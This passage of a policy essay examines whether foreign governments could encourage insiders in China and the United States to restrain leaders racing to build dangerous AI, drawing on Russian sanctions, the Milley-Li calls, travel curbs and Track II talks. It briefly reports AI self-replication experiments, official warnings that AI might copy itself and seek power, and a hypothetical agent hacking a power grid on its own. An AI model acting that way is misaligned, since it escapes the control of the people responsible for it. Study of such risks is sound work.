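The evidence for the split is also thin. It comes from an anonymous source in a magazine, and Hosmer calls any conclusions about Milošević's reasons somewhat speculative without Serbian documents or full interviews with the people involved. Nobody overthrew Milošević during the war. He lost power in October 2000 after losing an election he had expected to win, when the police and army did not crush the protests.

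Hosmer doubts that NATO could have won sooner by bombing Belgrade heavily from the start, partly because that might have "killed the hostage" by convincing Serbian leaders that they had little left to lose. In all six conflicts he compares, from Japan in 1945 to Serbia, leaders gave in more because of the damage they expected than the damage they had already suffered.

### Sanctions on Russian elites since 2022

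After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the foreign assets of many of Russia's richest people, partly in the hope that they would press Vladimir Putin to stop. Almost at once, this left much of the country's business elite with less to lose. A few spoke out, including the industrialist Oleg Deripaska and the banker Mikhail Fridman, who called for peace in the first days without attacking Putin. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of one of Russia's largest online banks, denounced the war that April and said he was then forced to sell his stake for a small fraction of its value.

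The war went on for years. Fridman, then living in London, had complained in March 2022 that anyone who thought he could tell Putin to stop the war was badly mistaken. He moved back to Moscow in October 2023. Putin told parliament in February 2023 that ordinary Russians felt no pity for people who had lost yachts and palaces abroad, and urged businessmen to invest at home. Many businessmen did well in Russia, some by cheaply buying the Russian operations of departing Western companies. Forbes counted 117 Russian billionaires in 2021, 83 in 2022 and 140 in 2025.

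One explanation is that the sanctions hit the wrong people. Putin allowed these men to be rich but did not need their support to stay in power, so few of them were insiders in the relevant sense. The most serious challenge to him came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, who commanded a private army. In June 2023 Prigozhin sent it towards Moscow because he thought the generals were running the war badly and wanted it fought better. He died in a plane crash two months later.

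The sanctions may also have tied some people more closely to Putin. In the most favourable case of the earlier revolt model, an insider who gets 100 inside the ruling coalition and 20 outside it rebels once the chance of catastrophe passes 46 per cent. Suppose the 20 is money held abroad, which the insider has in or out of office, and a foreign government freezes it permanently. Being inside is then worth 80 and being outside is worth nothing, so the insider rebels only once the chance of catastrophe passes 55 per cent.

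If the foreign government instead promises to release the money after a successful revolt, and the insider believes it, the limit falls below 33 per cent. So the same freeze can weaken loyalty or strengthen it, depending on whether there is a believable way out. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

Some sanctioned Russians did get off the lists. Britain lifted its sanctions on Tinkov in 2023, and the European Union dropped Arkady Volozh, a founder of the technology company Yandex, from its list in 2024 after he condemned the invasion. Both men were already living abroad, whereas an official in Moscow could not have followed their example and kept the job that made his opinion useful.

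A travel ban or asset freeze on an AI laboratory's chief engineer would create the same problem. The engineer would have one less reason to listen to foreigners and might lose the option of leaving.

### Reassurance between armed forces: Milley and Li

Reassurance is meant to calm a frightened government before it does something dangerous. The best-documented recent case involves General Mark Milley, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Trump and Biden. In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that China's leaders feared a US attack around the presidential election.

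Milley sets out the timeline in his memo for Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. On 22 October 2020, Mark Esper, the defence secretary, directed him to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. They spoke by secure video on 30 October, with staff present on both sides. Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November. On 31 December the Chinese army asked for another call, and the generals spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Officials in the defence secretary's office had reviewed Milley's talking points. By 30 January there were reports that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness.

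No war followed, but it is hard to say what the calls contributed. Trump's departure from office ten days before those reports would have calmed Beijing anyway. The memo is also Milley's own defence of his conduct. Christopher Miller, acting defence secretary in January, said he had not authorised such a call, whereas Milley testified that staff in Miller's office had helped coordinate it, as Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021) reported.

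The calls caused trouble for Milley after the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in their book *Peril* in September 2021. They called the conversations secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China if he were ordered to attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military*. Milley denied he would ever reveal a real plan. He told a House committee that his loyalty to the country was absolute and that civilian officials had known about all his conversations with Li, according to Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials*. Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* reported that Senator Marco Rubio had already accused him of working to "actively undermine" his commander-in-chief and called on Biden to fire him.

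Biden kept Milley in his post. In September 2023, shortly before Milley retired, Trump wrote that in earlier times the punishment for the call would have been death. Biden pre-emptively pardoned Milley in January 2025, on Biden's last day in office. Within days, the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew Milley's bodyguards and security clearance and ordered an inquiry into his conduct.

Milley lived in a democracy and had a legal duty to advise the president, an official dialogue with China to work within, and a written record. He also did not try to turn anyone against Trump in these calls. If contact this routine can lead to accusations of treason, an officer elsewhere who secretly discussed a leader's AI project with a foreign government would be taking an enormous risk. Milley's successors may already be more careful about what they say to Beijing.

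### How contact makes insiders look disloyal

A leader rarely knows what insiders say to foreigners, so has to judge them by the fact that they met. How suspicious a meeting looks depends on who else attends such meetings. Suppose a leader thinks that 10 per cent of officials are disloyal, and that loyal and disloyal officials are equally likely to go to a conference with foreign experts. The leader's suspicion of anyone who goes stays at 10 per cent. If the rival then announces that it hopes to turn officials against their leader, cautious loyal officials will stay at home. If disloyal officials are now five times as likely as loyal ones to attend, suspicion of each person who goes rises to about 36 per cent. That scares off more loyal officials, which makes attending look even worse. Peng Dehuai's accusers at Lushan treated his trip to the Soviet bloc as suspicious in much the same way.

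The leader can also respond by removing senior officials and consulting fewer people. Leaders evidently don't need foreign meddling to do this. Hitler replaced Blomberg and Fritsch before any foreigner had approached the plotters, and Xi Jinping has removed most of his top commanders for reasons outsiders can't verify. But a foreign campaign to win over generals gives a leader a respectable excuse to remove them, and gives ambitious subordinates an easy way to denounce a rival. The first officials to go would probably include those with the most foreign contacts, who may also be the best informed about the danger.

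Insiders may learn to protect themselves by sounding tougher than they are. A scientist who has just returned from a meeting with Americans has good reason to praise the national AI programme loudly, and foreign analysts could mistake that scientist for an enthusiast.

### Travel limits and closed exchanges

China has made it harder for its AI researchers to meet foreigners. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials were telling leading entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request in 2018. GZERO Media (2025) notes that officials issued warnings but no formal ban.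 Around the same time, DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

The controls then spread to private companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that academics and managers of state companies had faced passport controls for years, but the focus on AI and the extension to private firms were new. It was unclear which ranks or roles the rules covered. In April the government had also stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company started in China and based in Singapore, from leaving the country while it demanded that Meta undo its purchase of the firm.

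Formal rules followed that summer. Foreign investment regulations that took effect on 1 July restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, the government has been able to bar returning citizens from leaving again for six months to three years if they committed crimes abroad that endangered national security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) adds that breaking technology export rules can also lead to an exit ban. The authorities insist that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear, but an engineer invited to discuss how a model escaped its test environment would have to wonder whether the conversation counted as exporting technology.

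The limits are reportedly meant to prevent leaks, poaching and the loss of companies. Nobody has reported that Beijing acted to stop foreigners from warning its scientists about AI, so the limits are not evidence that such warnings have already backfired. But they do show that the government can cut off contact whenever it sees a reason to.

American lawmakers have also tried to restrict contact. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities" and required applicants to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress left it out of the final annual defence bill for fiscal 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. In May 2026 members of Congress tried again with a bill called SIRA. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling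 Hurts Human Progress* (2026), it would ban federal money for work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and people, including co-written papers and joint supervision of students.

The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency. Since 2011 the amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral projects with China. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, says the rule was due to take effect in December 2026 after a delay from October. About 88 per cent of the 50,000 public comments the Post analysed were negative. Both Chinese publications are state outlets with an interest in making Washington look responsible for restricting cooperation, but the proposals they describe are public.

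An apparent restriction on who can attend a conference can set off a boycott, even when nobody involved is trying to divide a regime. This happened with NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research meetings, which has long brought Chinese and American scientists together. On 23 March 2026 its organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad government database of sanctioned entities and implied that these could not take part, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Four days later, in its *Statement* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology ended funding for scholars to attend and said that NeurIPS 2026 papers would no longer count as major achievements in applications for its projects. The organisers later clarified which institutions they meant, as The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports.

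### Open dialogue or quiet targeting

The Pugwash scientists could meet for years, with the KGB watching, because both governments knew about the meetings and each thought it had something to gain. If a government announces that it wants to split a rival's leadership, the rival has a strong reason to cancel such meetings or to send only people who will report back. The insider strategy therefore endangers the channels it depends on. Keeping the aim secret may not solve this, since strategists debate such ideas in published papers that the rival's security services can read.

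Open dialogue is safer for insiders than secret contact because officials who attend an approved meeting can repeat what they heard without incriminating themselves. The same people can also meet repeatedly, which gave Mikhail Millionshchikov years to reconsider missile defence. Secret contact is unlikely to last as long. If the security services have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it in any month, they have about a 70 per cent chance of doing so within two years. Open talks also allow for the possibility that the leader is less reckless than foreigners think and does not need to be bypassed.

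Open dialogue is weakest in the situation the insider strategy is meant for, when a leader is set on the gamble. That leader can choose the delegates, read their reports and ignore the result. Kleist could never have delivered his message as part of an official German delegation. People who favour a quiet approach can also argue that a few individuals matter far more than the rest, and that a general or chief engineer who would never attend a conference might listen to a trusted foreign colleague for an hour. There is also no time for a study group if a launch is weeks away.

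A quiet approach from abroad puts nearly all of the danger on the insider, who may risk prison or execution, while the foreigner risks an embarrassing news story. The insider can't easily tell a sincere scientist from an intelligence officer or a provocateur sent by the leader to test loyalty. At Venlo, a similar deception fooled professional intelligence officers. In 1938 and again in 1939–40, the insiders made the approach. They knew which colleagues and routes they could trust, and had decided for themselves that the risk was worth taking. Outsiders who wait for insiders to contact them will miss some chances, but they will get fewer people killed.

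Another objection is that a rival can do the same in return. If Washington may encourage Chinese generals to restrain Xi, Beijing may encourage American officers and AI engineers to restrain their president. Kissinger told his Soviet hosts in 1967 that an outside voice could sway a president. Many American officials would call such encouragement from Beijing foreign interference, and an American who acted on a foreign government's instructions could be prosecuted for failing to register as its agent.

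If loss of control is a real danger and everyone's warnings are honest, the world seems safer when cautious people on both sides can hold back their leaders. But a government that does not believe in the danger could use the same method just to slow its competitor. It would find American laboratories easier to reach than Chinese ones, because American staff travel freely and argue in public. If such a campaign came to light, insiders in both countries would have more reason to distrust later warnings, including true ones.

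Publishing the evidence avoids some of this. Chinese and American engineers can read each other's public papers on how a model evaded its safeguards without having any contact to explain. Scientists from both countries can discuss the papers at an approved meeting without anyone mentioning a leader. But a government that only publishes can't tell a particular general what to do, or give an insider the secret assurance he needs in a crisis. It could keep a discreet channel for that insider, but it must not use the scientists' meetings to find him.

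## What insiders in China and the United States say about losing control of AI

China and the United States build nearly all of the most advanced AI systems, so they are the obvious places to try the strategy. Whether the first premise holds there depends on what insiders privately believe, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what insiders say in public. This is a bigger problem in China, where officials take a serious risk if they contradict Xi Jinping, so we learn very little when one agrees with him. Americans contradict Donald Trump every day, although the people who work for him tend to be more careful.

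### Loss of control in Chinese policy

The Chinese government has planned for loss of control since at least September 2024, when the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversaw the release of an AI safety framework. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the framework's drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator expanded the framework and added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, which is close to the "intelligence recursion" that MAIM is meant to deter. "Preventing loss of control" also became a governance principle, and an expert explained on the regulator's website that this covered threats to human survival. The September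 2026 framework, which Thorbecke thought was partly addressed to the West, covered loss of control again.

The frameworks show that regulators take the danger seriously enough to write it down, but they are official guidance, not law, so a company can depart from them without breaking any rule.

In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued more practical guidelines for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The term presumably covers an agent that deletes a company's files, so it describes a much milder problem than an AI that nobody can ever switch off.

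Xi himself has endorsed the general idea. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems to monitor the risks and respond to emergencies. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point to Trump when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

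This makes human control official policy at the highest level, but it does not commit Xi to stopping anything. A leader can believe in human control and still race to build superintelligence if he thinks his engineers can control it. The phrase also suits a party that wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens.

On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would join a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, did not say yes or no. She replied that safeguards against loss of control should improve in good time and that China supported talks at the United Nations, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026).

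### A minister's essay and a Party column

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a government outlet on 13 September 2026. He runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so he is much closer to being a member of Xi's winning coalition than any professor is. But the danger he described came from American AI: according to The Straits Times, he warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security across the board.

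A security minister who fears American AI may not fear that a Chinese system will escape. He may even want China to build stronger models faster, if only to defend itself. A foreigner who concluded from the headline that the minister was an ally against reckless AI development could be badly wrong.

The most alarming statement appeared on 27 November on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal. In a column on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), the columnist wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. The columnist added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

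The column is a commentary condensed from a longer article signed "Qingyuan", and it sets no policy. One sentence warns about survival, after others on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The columnist then complains that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of the world's large models and leave poorer countries with little say over the rules. The columnist uses every danger to argue that countries must govern AI together, which Chinese diplomats already want.

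Still, editors at a Party journal would be unlikely to publish a fear that the leadership considered defeatist, which is how Malenkov's rivals saw his remarks on nuclear war. A Chinese official who wants to raise the subject with colleagues can now quote *Qiushi* without mentioning any American. That may protect a cautious insider more than anything a foreign government could offer.

### Chinese scientists and company leaders

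Several well-known Chinese scientists have gone further than the regulators. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

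Later that year a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether existing models could copy themselves, the first half of that line. The researchers gave two models the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine out of ten. The models were following instructions on machines that already held their files, which is far easier than escaping from a guarded data centre. But Chinese scientists were reporting a danger in a Chinese model, so their colleagues could not easily dismiss the result as an American trick to slow China down.

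These are all personal or academic views, though the scientists seem to have some standing with the government. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching, and Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor who has signed warnings about extreme risks, has led an expert committee that advises on AI governance. Outsiders don't know whether any of them has told Xi that a Chinese project might escape human control, or whether he would want to hear it. The scientists also don't run the projects, so the companies could keep training their models if the scientists refused to help.

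Some people who run AI laboratories want AI to improve itself. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's conference in September 2025 that AI matching human abilities was only the beginning. He described a later stage in which AI would improve itself and surpass people, and presented superintelligence as the ultimate goal. This need not cross the red line, since Wu could explicitly approve the self-improvement. But it fits the earlier expectation that the head of an AI laboratory would be less cautious than other insiders.

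The views of other industry figures, such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Huawei's Eric Xu, are harder to determine. Liang's company continues to build the kind of AI agents he has warned about. Each man's public statements might be much the same whether or not he privately wanted the government to slow the whole industry down.

### What Chinese military writers say

Chinese officers have written much about AI in war but, in public, little about AI escaping human control altogether. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes strategists in the People's Liberation Army who expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. This would weaken human control, but some saw it mainly as a change China had to master before its rivals.

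Later writers focus more on machines that do not work. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report. The writers, who included officers and defence researchers, worried about poor data, inadequate testing and networks that an enemy could disrupt or deceive. These worries are useful to the strategy because an officer who has them might well delay a launch. But better engineering would resolve most of them, and the officer might then have no further objection.

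These articles are also written for publication, so we can't learn from them what Xi's commanders say to him in private. After his purges, some may say very little. Chinese diplomats do ask for restraint, but they speak for the foreign ministry, which does not command troops. In September 2026, Sun Lei, a deputy ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to treat military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

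### What Trump has said

In February 2024, as a candidate, Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". But in office he cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI safety and treated the technology largely as a contest with China. In September 2026 he dismissed the calls to slow down.

Trump sounded a little more cautious after meeting Xi in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he opposed any global regulation that might stifle the technology, though he granted that it had harmful elements to manage carefully.

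These remarks are hard to interpret because Trump says "super intelligence", or SI, where other people say AI. The White House announced in September that he and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Yangcheng Pai, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026), and it went on using "artificial intelligence". So when Trump says he and Xi have a strong interest in SI, he may just mean AI, not machines that far outdo people.

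Nothing here shows that Trump is risk-acceptant. His public reasons could just as well be those of a leader who doubts the danger, or who fears it less than losing to China.

### Employees who want a slower pace

The clearest American dissent comes from employees of the AI companies. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They know the systems well, and they publicly criticized a race that their salaries depend on. Signing was fairly risky, which makes their concern more credible, although the risk to each person is smaller when a thousand colleagues sign too.

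The letter is weaker evidence for the second premise. The signatories asked the government to act but did not threaten to stop work if it refused. Most of the companies' many thousands of employees did not sign. The signatories also asked for the means to slow down together, so someone could sign the letter and still oppose any American pause that China did not match.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

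Bengio's advice is nearly the opposite of what the insider strategy needs. A resignation removes a cautious person from the room where someone will eventually decide whether to launch. If enough people resign, as Coxon and Robinson did, their replacements will probably be less worried. But a large group that left together could delay a project more than if its members stayed and objected one at a time.

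Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, but judges current models low-risk. Real insiders can evidently believe the risk exceeds the 6 per cent limit in the worked gamble and keep working, perhaps because they think the company would be more dangerous without them.

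The statement closest to open acceptance of the risk also comes from industry. At the launch of an xAI model in July 2025, Elon Musk said he expected AI to be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "like to be alive to see it happen". One remark at a product launch is weak evidence of how Musk would decide, and he backed the call for a slower pace the following year. But it suggests that the risk-acceptant leader might run a company rather than a country, in which case the insiders who matter would be the company's engineers and directors.

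### American officers and officials

American officers have said publicly that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, which is a narrower question than losing control of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders but must never make the decisions for them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, now takes part in unofficial talks with China on military AI. Neither man was opposing a president. Biden also wanted humans to make nuclear decisions, and a general can insist on that while favouring rapid work on AI for everything else.

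The civilians around Trump are not obviously more cautious than he is. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read a well-known scenario in which AI escapes control. Asked whether the government might have to pause, he wondered what would happen if China did not. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. If Hegseth believes that, he would be a poor insider to rely on to restrain a launch.

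Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause. He later said he wanted the talks with China to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These safeguards are more specific than Trump's minimum guardrails but compatible with them, and Bessent presented the talks as Trump's own initiative.

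Officials may be more worried in private. The president can dismiss any of them, and after what happened to Milley, a serving general would have good reason not to discuss such fears with a journalist. Their public statements show no sign of a group preparing to hold Trump back.

### Whether either country has the gap

In China, the public evidence does not show that insiders fear losing control of AI more than Xi does. Xi, the regulator, the *Qiushi* columnist and the senior scientists all endorse human control, and the people who sound most enthusiastic about self-improving AI run companies. If these statements are sincere, outsiders might do better to help a fairly cautious leader resist ambitious executives than to try to split him from elites and scientists. American physicists did something similar when they helped Gorbachev's advisers argue against a Soviet version of Star Wars.

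But the statements may not be sincere. Once Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, officials will repeat it whether or not they are frightened. Even if Xi were privately willing to gamble and his officials were terrified, their speeches would read the same.

The United States does have a visible gap between the president and many of the people who build AI. The worried researchers matter to the projects, but Trump does not need their support to stay in office. The officials he works with most closely mostly share his view of the race, at least in public. Researchers could still restrain a launch by refusing to do the work, but staff at the major companies have not yet stopped a frontier model this way.

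The Republicans lost the November 2026 midterm elections, so from January Trump's opponents will control the congressional committees that can call researchers to testify. They won't need anyone to split the president from his inner circle, and they can listen to a worried engineer without asking whether the engineer is loyal to Trump.

A supporter of the strategy could reply that it is too early to look for the gap, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to switch on a system that might be uncontrollable. People who now agree with their leader may change their minds when they see the test results. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to keep up contacts in case a gap appears, but not to start approaching generals now.

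### Track II talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

Track II talks, the closest current equivalent of Pugwash, are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from two countries, usually held with their governments' knowledge. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and New America, describes several substantial discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. People could speak candidly because they did not have to reach a public agreement. Shanahan has noticed a change among the Chinese participants, who now admit that China is behind in some areas but think AI is too important not to discuss.

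The talks have sometimes contributed directly to diplomacy. China cut off military contacts in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, says the Americans used Track II meetings to try out ideas for restoring those contacts, then raised the ideas in formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks in November 2023.

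Shanahan gives Track II even more credit for the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. He told NPR that the statement was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue" on that subject. He was involved in such talks and should know what participants discussed, but he also has a reason to think they mattered. American and Chinese diplomats had also held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The unofficial talks probably helped, but nobody has shown that the leaders would have refused without them.

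The statement is an encouraging precedent for the insider strategy because it suggests that channels can work, but it is almost no evidence that leaders would accept restraint. Neither leader wanted a machine to decide when to launch his missiles, so both could agree without giving up anything they valued. The statement also has no means of verification. Persuading a government to cancel an AI project when it expects to win would be much harder.

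Experts told NPR that American delegates to the talks tend to raise cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese delegates think more about the regime's stability and making their own hardware. Since three national frameworks discuss runaway AI, loss of control is probably a genuine Chinese concern that ranks below others. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which also runs such talks, thinks they can buy time and lay groundwork but still need support from governments.

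### The incident channel and the November dialogue

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the latest round of trade talks with the United States had included a first dialogue on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington, both sides confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue, and Xinhua reported that the next round would be in November (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

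Bessent said on about 10 November that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what a government should do when it received a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe a message that no one had ordered the break-in.

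Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle these questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved and set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. The account also interviewed a former OpenAI engineer and a Californian state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could move ahead of Washington. The interviews were ordinary journalism, but an American official worried about foreign influence might see them as Beijing looking for sympathetic people below the president.

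It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October Mao Ning would not give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later produced no specific safety mechanism, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or published any decision from it.

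They may have met privately. But when officials held the first meeting of a new trade board by video on 13 November, the Chinese commerce ministry announced it within a week (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A successful AI meeting would have been at least as good news for two leaders who wanted to look friendly. The AI round may simply have been delayed, and Trump and Xi expected to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

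Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. The official dialogue depends on that relationship, and so far Bessent and the trade negotiators have largely handled it. An engineer who discovered that a Chinese or American model was escaping would still have no agreed way to tell the engineers on the other side.
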